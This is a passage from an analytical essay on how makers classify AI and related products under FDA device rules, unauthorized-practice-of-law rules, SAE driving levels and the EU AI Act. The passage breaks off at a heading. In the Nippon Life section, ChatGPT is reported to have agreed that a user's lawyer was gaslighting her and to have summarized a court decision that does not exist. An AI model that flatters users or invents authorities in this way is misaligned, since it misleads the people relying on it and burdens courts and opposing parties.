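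None of this is likely to produce rules soon. Covington pointed out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance years later. According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), the agency was still planning its policy in early November 2026. It has also listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing. Until the FDA issues rules, developers have to judge for themselves whether they need to approach it.

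### Companies that sought review

UpDoc, a small California company, accepted that its product was a device. Its app helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A doctor sets the treatment plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking, and the app calculates the next dose using the doctor's rules. If a reported symptom is not covered by the plan, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

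UpDoc says its app uses language models to talk to patients, while a fixed algorithm works out the dose. Under the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company can make certain later changes without a new application, but only if the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

This design prevents the worst danger, a model inventing a dose, but the model could still record the wrong number. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records "one fifty", the patient could get the wrong instruction even though the calculator works correctly. The decision summary reports that patients and doctors could use the app safely in usability tests, but it doesn't give a rate for this kind of mistake by the conversational part.

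The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The company had to show that the app was as safe and effective as an existing insulin calculator, and did so without clinical testing (FDA, 2025). Review can therefore be quick for a narrow product with an established predecessor. A chatbot that discusses any illness with anyone has no such predecessor and would need far more evidence. Developers of the broadest products, which are also the hardest to check, therefore benefit most from the lighter category.

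UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 and described the app as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. Later that year, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI. Both statements may be defensible, because the FDA may regard the device as a calculator with a new way of entering data. In its public documents on UpDoc, the agency describes a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model, as Innolitics noted in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

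In 2024, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to analyze users' readings and give personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not need a submission to the FDA. Unlike UpDoc, it does not set insulin doses, so a lighter category may be appropriate, but the company made that initial judgment itself.

Woebot Health, by contrast, pursued FDA authorization for a prescription version of its chatbot, which led people through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy using replies that staff had written in advance. The company closed the app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

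A founder's explanation for a failed product deserves some caution, especially as Woebot was also competing with free chatbots that could talk about anything. But that competition is part of the same problem, because those rivals could reach the same users without asking the FDA. Woebot therefore gained little from using scripted replies, which were much easier to check than a language model's.

| Product | Purpose its maker describes | Position with the FDA |
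|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Supporting medical care, without diagnosis or treatment | No review |
| Ash | General wellness and mental health support | No review |
| Dexcom's AI feature | Wellness recommendations from glucose readings | No submission, by the company's own judgment |
| UpDoc | Insulin instructions under a doctor's plan | Cleared in 85 days |
| Woebot | Exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy | Pursued authorization, then closed |
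| Limbic | Cognitive behavioral therapy by phone | In a pilot, exempt from authorization before sale |

The companies that avoid review are behaving rationally. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while companies wait for the agency to say what it wants.

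TEMPO, the pilot in the table's last row, is one attempt to change that. It lets companies collect data from real patients without getting authorization first. Limbic can therefore say openly that its AI voice agent provides therapy, which Ash's maker avoids saying. Patients in the pilot still risk using an unproven product, but at least the company has told the FDA what the product is for and is gathering evidence on whether it works.

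## Legal information, legal advice and AI

People ask chatbots about leases, debts and divorces as well as blood tests. US states restrict legal advice more directly than the FDA restricts health advice. Anyone may publish legal information, which describes the law in general terms. Legal advice applies the law to one person's situation, and usually only a licensed lawyer may give it to someone else. Giving legal advice without a required license is called the unauthorized practice of law. Courts can order the offender to stop, and some states also treat unauthorized practice as a crime.

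People may still represent themselves. A tenant can argue her own case in court, but a friend without a license generally may not advise her on it.

### How states define the practice of law

Each state has its own definition of the practice of law, and many are very broad. The Texas definition includes preparing court documents, managing a client's case and "any service requiring the use of legal skill or knowledge", such as drafting a will whose legal effect depends on the facts (Counsel Stack, *Texas Statutes § 81.101*). Judges may add to this list. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition includes "all advice to clients" and all action taken for them in legal matters, as the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quoted it in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

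Read literally, these definitions could make it illegal to explain a parking ticket to a neighbor. One common way to narrow them is to ask whether someone applied the law to another person's facts. But the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, lists this test among the formulas that fail to describe the line adequately, and adds that many courts prefer to decide case by case (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021)).

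The line between legal information and legal advice depends mainly on what a service does. If a company analyzes a customer's lease and tells him to stop paying rent, it has given him legal advice, even if it calls the service "information". Claims matter too, since Illinois also forbids unlicensed people from holding themselves out as providers of legal services, but avoiding such claims is not enough to comply with the law.

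The rule was not always this strict. In 1842, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Illinois already required a license, and its supreme court explained in 1841 that the requirement protected clients from the ignorance of "pretenders". Corporations later competed with lawyers for legal work, and Illinois banned them from doing it in 1917. The license therefore protects lawyers from competitors as well as clients from bad advice, so it is hard to take every defense of it at face value.

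### A tenant facing eviction

Suppose a tenant is behind on rent and her landlord sends a written notice telling her to leave within three days, but her state requires five days' notice. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks what to do. The table lists four possible answers.

| Answer | What the chatbot has done | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| "A landlord usually has to give notice and go to court before removing a tenant." | Described the law in general | Information |
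| "Your state requires five days' written notice." | Found the rule for her state | Information |
| "If a notice gives less than five days, a tenant can ask the judge to dismiss the case." | Chosen a rule that fits her facts and left her to apply it | Disputed |
| "Your notice is invalid because it gave you only three days. Don't move out. Here is a response to file with the court." | Applied the rule, recommended an action and drafted a document | Advice |

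A charity could print the first three answers in a leaflet without much legal risk. The third is harder to classify when it comes from a chatbot, because it was selected based on what the tenant typed. The answer begins with "if", but she already knows her notice gave her three days, so she has almost nothing left to work out. Supplement sellers do something similar when they leave "when taking insulin" off a claim about blood sugar and let customers with diabetes fill it in themselves.

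The fourth answer is the most useful to a tenant with three days and no lawyer, but it could do her the most harm. Her lease might validly allow a shorter notice period, and the chatbot has not asked about it. If she relies on a defense that fails, she could lose her home after passing up a chance to negotiate. The first answer carries less risk for the company, but it doesn't tell her what to do next, so she could miss a deadline.

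A single conversation can also move through all four answers in a few minutes. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA expressed concern about the same shift from information to instructions. A company that describes its product as "legal information" chooses that description once, before it knows what anyone will ask.

### Quicken Family Lawyer and the Texas exemption

In 1992 a Texas appeals court held that a layman's self-help manual on wills was the unauthorized practice of law, according to the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), an analysis for state legislators. A printed manual gives every reader the same text, so the ruling went well beyond advice about one person's facts.

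Quicken Family Lawyer was a stronger target. Parsons Technology sold it to consumers who wanted to prepare their own wills, contracts and other documents. The program asked questions, picked a form based on the answers, and produced a customized document. The state's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee sued to stop the sales. Six of the committee's nine members were attorneys, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*.

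Parsons argued that practicing law required personal contact between two people. In January 1999 a federal judge, Barefoot Sanders, disagreed and banned the sale of its program in Texas. A case summary, PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, explains that he looked at the kind of service the program provided, whether or not a human delivered it. He also rejected Parsons' free speech defense, treating the unauthorized-practice law as a regulation of professional conduct.

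The program displayed a disclaimer advising users to consult an attorney the first time they opened it, but not on later uses or on the packaging. The disclaimer didn't protect Parsons, as one would expect under a function-based line. By the judge's reasoning, giving the tenant the fourth answer would be practicing law, and giving the third might be too.

#### The 1999 statute

Texas legislators changed the law within five months. Their first draft exempted books, forms, websites and software that clearly indicated no lawyer licensed in Texas had prepared them. That wording was awkward because a publisher might well have hired a Texas lawyer to help. An amendment instead required products to "clearly and conspicuously state" that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice.

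The exemption took effect on June 18. Eleven days later, in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, cited the new statute and lifted the ban on Quicken Family Lawyer. The court did not consider whether Judge Sanders had been right about the old law. Parsons could now sell a program that did the same things as the banned one, as long as it displayed the statement properly.

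Texas thus replaced a function-based line with a claims-based one for software. It requires less of sellers than DSHEA does, because a publisher gets the exemption by including a one-sentence warning, without having to substantiate its claims or notify an agency. Critics of the bill pointed out that it did not prohibit labeling that contradicted the warning, so a package could carry the warning and still promise to replace an attorney. The final wording did not fix this, although Texas kept separate criminal penalties for people who pose as lawyers.

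It is less clear whether the exemption covers chatbots. It applies to the design, distribution, display or sale of "computer software, or similar products". The current text, reproduced in TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases*, does not mention AI. A developer could argue that a chatbot is plainly software. The committee could reply that a company that generates a new answer for each customer is providing a service, not selling a product.

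The developer probably has the better reading of the exemption. Opponents warned legislators in 1999 about "cyber lawyers" that question users and give opinions on their problems, and the legislature exempted software anyway. But a publisher could check every form in Quicken Family Lawyer before selling it, whereas nobody can check every answer a language model might give. The legislators may therefore have accepted a smaller risk than their wording now allows.

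### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

The FTC can act against a company for exaggerating its legal abilities without deciding whether the company practiced law. It did so against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions for $36 every two months and called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The company said the service could draft "ironclad" demand letters, prepare small claims cases and produce custody agreements.

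The FTC's *Complaint* describes a much cruder product. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault needed to give only a short phrase about the incident. If she added details, the chatbot replied with an irrelevant message about her account settings. The service then produced a half-page letter that repeated her phrase and demanded money. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

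DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. According to the FTC, its employees had not checked most of the documents and advice for accuracy, and it had not hired any lawyers to do so. Its website carried an admiring quotation attributed to the Los Angeles Times. The quotation came from a high school student's opinion piece on a page for young contributors.

These were allegations, and DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying them. The FTC announced the case in September 2024 and finalized the order in January 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company had to:

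- pay $193,000
- notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023
- stop claiming that its service works like a human lawyer, or performs any other professional service like a professional, unless it has reliable evidence
- keep the tests and studies it relies on for such claims, along with any that contradict them.

The last duty improves on supplement law, which lets a company certify that it has evidence without disclosing unfavorable studies. The order normally lasts 20 years and also covers medical and psychological services, so DoNotPay could not avoid it by switching from legal to medical advice. But the payment was modest, equal to one year's revenue from about 900 customers at the subscription price in the complaint.

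One advocacy group asked the FTC to make DoNotPay warn users that its legal advice might be inaccurate, and another asked for audits before and after release. The FTC refused both requests in its letters to commenters, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), because it thought the ban on unsupported claims was enough. That is a fair answer to a case about advertising, but the order doesn't stop the company from selling untested legal letters if it describes them modestly.

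The State Bar of California had objected to the service itself. It opened an investigation in November 2021, and two months later DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". In June 2023 the bar sent a cease-and-desist notice, alleging that the service amounted to the unauthorized practice of law. DoNotPay said the same day that it had removed the phrase and every product on its website that generated legal documents. The FTC found the phrase still in use on app store pages that November.

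The two approaches can give a developer conflicting incentives. One claim that the FTC order restricts is that the service works by "applying the relevant laws to subscribers' particular legal and factual situations", which is close to an ordinary definition of legal advice. A company with excellent test results could truthfully make this claim under the order, but a state bar could then cite it as an admission that the company gives legal advice. A developer whose product works therefore has a reason to call it "information", just as a supplement company with good evidence about a disease has a reason not to name the disease. If the developer does so, customers cannot easily tell its product from an untested one.

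### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The main 2026 lawsuit concerns a product whose maker does not call it a lawyer. Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life Insurance Company of America after it stopped paying her long-term disability benefits. They settled in January 2024, and the court dismissed her case permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her the settlement made this impossible.

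According to Nippon Life's complaint, filed on March 4, 2026, in federal court in Chicago, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which a judge denied in February 2025. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. The company counted 21 motions in the first case after her request to reopen it, and 44 motions and similar requests in the second. One of her filings cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a court decision that does not exist. When someone later asked ChatGPT about the decision, ChatGPT summarized it.

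Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, and helping her misuse the courts.

#### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It told the court that ChatGPT is not a person and does not have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also called ChatGPT a research aid that improves access to justice, and said users agree not to rely on it in place of professional advice. OpenAI argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself, and that the judge in her own case was responsible for dealing with bad arguments.

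Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it can give any. The criticism is partly right. OpenAI can consistently say that ChatGPT is useful and has no intentions, since the same is true of a law library. But it is much harder to believe that a program can write a motion citing the correct federal rule without using "any degree" of legal knowledge. A court in Texas rejected Parsons' similar argument about personal contact, though that ruling doesn't bind a court in Illinois.

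Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is the defendant, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. This seems right for the licensing claim, since the Quicken Family Lawyer case did not require proof that the software intended anything. The claim about the settlement is weaker because it requires OpenAI to have known about the agreement and meant to disrupt it. Nippon Life points to OpenAI's systems for monitoring conversations, but automated scanning of an enormous number of chats is poor evidence that anyone at the company knew about one woman's settlement.

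The licensing claim also has problems. Kalish notes that Nippon Life sued under the older Illinois statute on unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 law on corporations, which seems to fit better. The license requirement also exists largely to protect the person who receives the advice, and Nippon Life was that person's opponent. A judge could dismiss the suit for reasons like these without deciding whether ChatGPT gives legal advice. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish published his analysis.

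#### Changing the words or the product

Nippon Life also alleges that on October 29, 2025, OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. The earlier terms had no such rule, and most of the events in the complaint happened before the change. If ChatGPT will still draft a motion when a user asks for one, the new terms change little beyond how the product is described.

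Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the fault in the Nippon case lay in ChatGPT's design. On this view, the line between legal information and unauthorized practice depends on what a developer builds a system to do, and disclaimers don't settle it. Judge Sanders took a similar approach in 1999. This approach would give OpenAI a reason to change the answers themselves, for example by having ChatGPT tell a user plainly that a court is unlikely to reopen a case she has settled. Such an answer would have helped Dela Torre, but it is itself legal advice, so a developer afraid of the licensing rule might prefer a vague answer to a correct one.

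Some lawmakers have focused on what chatbots say about themselves. When Nippon Life sued, New York legislators were considering a bill to bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue. The ban would probably not have changed much in Dela Torre's case, because she evidently knew that ChatGPT wasn't a lawyer. She told a court that it was "a tool specifically designed to help" people without lawyers.

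### Access to justice and the bar's reply

Many people without lawyers already use these tools. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. A strict licensing rule would take help away from many of them, and most could not replace it with a lawyer.

In 1999, supporters of the Texas exemption argued that lawyers' fees kept ordinary people from learning about and protecting their rights, and that many legal problems were too simple to justify the expense. They said buyers had enough common sense to know that a program was not an attorney. They also said there were no documented consumer complaints about self-help materials, while complaints about licensed lawyers were common.

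The point about cost is persuasive. The tenant with three days to leave may otherwise get no help, so comparing the chatbot's answer only with a good lawyer's is unfair. The lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, because someone who loses a case over a badly drafted form may never learn that the form was the reason. DoNotPay's subscribers did complain, according to the FTC, that the service ignored important legal issues and produced documents they could not use.

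The House Research Organization also recorded opponents' arguments, which are the ones bar regulators tend to make. No witness testified against the bill, however, and the State Bar's witness took no side. Opponents said that legal advice requires considering every relevant fact, that only licensing ensures that the adviser knows the law, and that national products might miss differences in Texas law. They also said that a person harmed by a computer program could not complain to the State Bar or sue, as a client harmed by an incompetent lawyer can.

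The lack of a remedy is the most serious of these objections, and a disclaimer makes it worse if it helps the company avoid liability. Short disclaimers also change few people's minds, so the sentence Texas requires probably doesn't make users much more careful. The claim that only licensing can ensure good advice is too strong, because a state could test a chatbot on hundreds of realistic eviction cases. That would reveal more about the chatbot's answers than a bar exam reveals about how a lawyer will handle a particular client.

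Bad advice also burdens people who never used the chatbot. Nippon Life had to answer dozens of filings, and judges had to read them. Dela Torre's case is a poor example of the need for access, because she already had a lawyer who had given her the right answer. She preferred ChatGPT's answer, which agreed with her. The case for letting a chatbot advise the tenant is much stronger because she has no other advice, provided that someone has checked whether the chatbot's advice on evictions is any good. Texas did not ask publishers for evidence of quality in 1999, and the FTC asks for it only when a company advertises how well its product works.

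## Driver assistance and the EU AI Act: makers who choose their own category

A carmaker decides for itself whether a driving feature is assistance, which a person must supervise, or automation, which can drive unsupervised. In the European Union, AI developers similarly decide whether their product is "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Both choices are more formal than a supplement seller's because a technical standard or a statute defines the categories. A wrong choice can also do more damage, since a car or a medical AI system that hasn't been properly checked can kill someone.

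### The SAE levels of driving automation

Carmakers use the levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Each level describes how a feature and a person share the work of driving.

| Level | What the manufacturer designed the feature to do | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Steer or control speed | Do the rest and supervise |
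| 2 | Steer and control speed together | Supervise at all times |
| 3 | Drive under set conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drive under set conditions and deal with its own failures | Nothing while the feature is driving |
| 5 | Drive wherever a person could | Nothing |

A feature's level depends on the manufacturer's design intent, not on how well the feature drives when tested. SAE had a good reason for this, because the levels set out who is responsible for watching the road and dealing with trouble, which a driving test cannot reveal. Even if a car went a thousand miles without help, the test wouldn't show whether its maker had prepared it for a failure on the next mile or was relying on the driver to step in.

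A more capable feature can therefore have a lower level. In June 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let Mercedes-Benz offer Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature that worked only on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also handles city streets, but it is Level 2 because Tesla requires the driver to supervise it. Some owners use it for 95% of their trips but are still legally responsible for the car, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

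A company should tell drivers to supervise if the software still makes mistakes. The instruction also benefits the company, because the driver gets much of the blame for a crash. As the software improves, drivers have less to do and probably find it harder to keep paying attention, but the system's automation level stays the same.

### Tesla and California's permit rules

California requires companies to get one permit before testing autonomous vehicles on public roads and another before offering them to the public. Companies with testing permits must report collisions to the DMV. These rules start at Level 3, so Tesla could put Full Self-Driving in its customers' cars without the DMV first reviewing its safety.

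In correspondence with the California DMV in late 2020, Tesla classified its city driving feature as Level 2 and listed things the feature could not reliably handle, such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. On its website, however, Tesla described to customers a system designed for both short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" (quoted in the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

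That sentence is awkward for Tesla because it describes a design intent, and design intent determines a feature's SAE level. Under J3016, a Level 4 feature is still Level 4 while its developer tests it with a safety driver. One could argue that Tesla was developing such a feature and using its customers as the safety drivers.

The argument has some force under the SAE standard but less under California law, which defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without a human controlling or monitoring it. The DMV stated in 2025 that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not. By the state's account, then, Tesla's cars were in the right category despite having the wrong name.

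Under supplement law, a company that writes "relieves depression" on a bottle makes its product a drug in law, even if the capsule does nothing. Tesla's use of the name "Full Self-Driving" did not move its cars out of the lighter category, because the cars could not do what the name promised. Tesla could therefore claim more to its customers than to the regulator without changing which permits it needed. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* (2026), which is openly hostile to the company, makes much the same complaint.

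### California's case against the names

The DMV could still act against the advertising. It began investigating in 2021 and later filed accusations against Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state. (The agency dates the accusations to November 2023, though press reports of them go back to 2022.)

Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016, and that the company had relied on the agency's "implicit approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. A company that has spent years building a brand can fairly complain when an agency objects so late, but the delay doesn't make the name accurate. Supplement sellers cannot treat the FDA's silence as approval either. Under the test the court applied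 in *Pearson*, the speech argument was weak if the names were misleading.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla in November. According to Electrek, the judge wrote that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and called the name Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

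The distinction is sensible. An aircraft's autopilot needs a pilot to watch it, so Tesla could defend the name "Autopilot" as literally accurate even if many buyers misunderstood it. Nobody could defend "full self-driving" that way when the car needed a driver. The supplement claim "supports the immune system" is like "Autopilot", because a seller can defend its literal meaning while customers infer something stronger. The FDA usually permits such phrases.

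The judge proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "autopilot" or face suspension of its dealer license. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licenses, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It also sued in the Superior Court of California in February 2026 to overturn the finding, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* (2026). The company argues that the DMV never proved consumers were confused about whether the cars could drive safely without a human at the wheel.

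Tesla's own evidence weakens its case on that point. Electrek reports that a poll by the company's expert found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. The article doesn't describe the questions, so the exact share is uncertain, but a third would be a lot for a product that can kill people when they trust it too much.

#### What changed for drivers

The DMV took more than four years to get the names changed, and Tesla paid no fine in the case. But a threat to stop a company from selling cars in California is much stronger than an FDA warning letter, and that may explain why Tesla complied within the deadline. Supplement sellers don't need a comparable license, so the FDA has none to suspend.

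In the United States, Tesla still calls the system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)." Like the notice on the acne app, "(Supervised)" contradicts the claim it qualifies, although it at least appears in the name itself. Tesla uses a clearer name in Europe. In *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, Lambert (2026) reported that the company switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" there after Germany called the old name misleading.

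Buyers have themselves had trouble suing over the advertising. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out an order that let thousands of California customers sue Tesla as a group. The customers could not show that every member had seen Tesla's statement that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. Its reasoning makes it hard for buyers to sue as a group over marketing, because each buyer may have seen something different.

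Federal safety law depends less on the advertising. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate a defect and require a recall whatever level the maker assigns, and since 2021 it has required carmakers to report serious crashes that involve Level 2 features. In October 2025 it opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas after linking Full Self-Driving to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Without the number of miles driven, these figures do not show whether the software is more dangerous than an ordinary driver, but they give officials something to investigate, which the FDA lacked while Metabolife withheld its customers' calls.

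Level 2 status hasn't fully protected Tesla in court either. A federal judge upheld a $243 million verdict against the company over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and Electrek reports that Tesla settled at least four more crash cases after the verdict.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act mostly leaves cars to Europe's vehicle approval rules. How it treats many other systems depends on their intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Officials determine this purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents.

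The EU definition is narrower than the American idea of intended use. It mentions only material that the provider writes, though the technical documents should describe what the system can do. The FDA can, at least in principle, also consider a product's design and what the company knows about its customers.

The Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. A provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse when it manages the system's risks. But if the intended purpose keeps the system out of the high-risk category, the high-risk rules do not require the provider to prepare for a dangerous use, even if it clearly foresees one.

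#### The two routes to high-risk status

The first route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The second route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and emergency patient triage.

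A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses in Annex III, the provider itself checks whether the system meets them.

For a health chatbot, the first route usually matters most. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on intended purpose, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an outside assessment. A company that says its chatbot diagnoses illness will therefore probably face both the device rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules. If it successfully describes the same chatbot as a "wellness" product, it may avoid both.

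Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but generally not a chatbot that helps a tenant answer an eviction notice, so legal chatbots face lighter rules. The Act prioritizes systems that influence the judge's decision.

Calling an AI system "assistance" is not supposed to keep it out of the Act's high-risk category. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, involving a human has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't use that oversight as a reason to leave the category. In driving, by contrast, requiring a human to supervise a feature puts it in Level 2.

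### The exemption a provider grants itself

A provider can also accept that its system falls within Annex III and still decide that it isn't high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
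- prepares material for an assessment.

A tool that converts job applications into a standard format could avoid being classed as high-risk, but one that scores applicants on their personal histories could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Nobody has to approve the exemption, but Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before putting the system on the market and to give it to national authorities on request. Article 49 also requires the provider to register itself and the system in an EU database. A company can be fined if an authority finds that it misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

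The American supplement notice is weaker on each point. A seller can send the notice after the first sale and without including its evidence. If the FDA objects to a disease claim and the seller drops it, the seller usually pays no penalty.

If a provider decides that its system's intended purpose lies outside Annex III, it doesn't have to register the system or record the reasons for its classification under Article 6(4). A company that described a hiring tool as a general document summarizer, for example, would leave no entry for officials to check. The most evasive providers are therefore the hardest to find, like supplement sellers who never notify the FDA.

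### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU delayed some of the Act's rules through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Technical standards were late, and companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how to show that they complied. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for uses in Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and those for safety components and regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

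Systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the law firm Cooley, the exception covers a type and model, so a company can keep selling new units of an old design. DSHEA made a similar exception for dietary ingredients on sale before October 1994. Developers update AI systems far more often than manufacturers reformulate dietary ingredients, so how long AI systems stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

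#### Registration

The Commission proposed ending registration for providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but shortened the form, so providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. Someone searching the database will see which of the four conditions a company relied on, but not why the company thought it applied.

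Officials can still request the full assessment, but a rival or a journalist could have spotted a weak justification in the summary, which would have helped an agency with few staff. Keeping the register was the more important decision, because officials need to know about an exemption before they can question it.

#### Safety components

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under the recitals, which explain the law's aims, this purpose is "determined by the provider" (European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends does not have a safety function. According to the law firm William Fry, most smart-home appliances will fall outside the high-risk category for this reason.

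The first part of the definition would make evasion easy on its own, but under the second part, a component also counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. New Article 6(1b) applies this test even to AI that the provider uses only for convenience. Suppose a company adds AI to a gas boiler and advertises it as a way to save energy. If a malfunction could fill the house with carbon monoxide, the AI is a safety component regardless of the advertising. American supplement law has safety rules too, but the ephedra case showed how long it can take to apply them after a product is on sale.

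The legislators justified the change by saying that the old definition was unclear and risked putting too many systems in the high-risk category. They gave no figures in the recitals. Systems wrongly left out of the category are just as hard to count, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and officials have had no exemptions to check. Any estimate of how often providers will misclassify their systems is therefore a guess for now.

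#### Sexual images without consent

In at least one case, the Omnibus went beyond intended purpose. From December 2, 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems whose makers intend such output. It also covers systems whose design or capabilities make that output foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

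An image generator's maker therefore cannot avoid the ban by calling its product a photo editor, and has to make the safeguards work. The EU was evidently willing to disregard a provider's description when it thought the harm was serious enough, and it could have written a similar rule for dangerous medical advice. Such a rule would be harder to apply, because experts can disagree about whether an answer to a patient was bad, while the banned images are usually easier to recognize.

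### General-purpose models and changes of purpose

A general-purpose model has no single use for a provider to describe. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tries to deal with this by calling for all of the provider's materials to be read together.

If those materials present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude a use that the developer promotes elsewhere. For example, a developer could not exclude hiring decisions by forbidding them in its terms if its sales page showed a recruiter using the system to rank applicants.

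The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The draft's approach to marketing is sound and resembles the FDA's practice of reading a supplement's label together with its website. But a developer can comply by excluding high-risk uses clearly and consistently in everything it publishes. The paragraph on general-purpose systems doesn't require the developer to make the model refuse those uses. A company could therefore stay outside the high-risk category while its model still ranks any applications a user pastes in.

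#### Article 25

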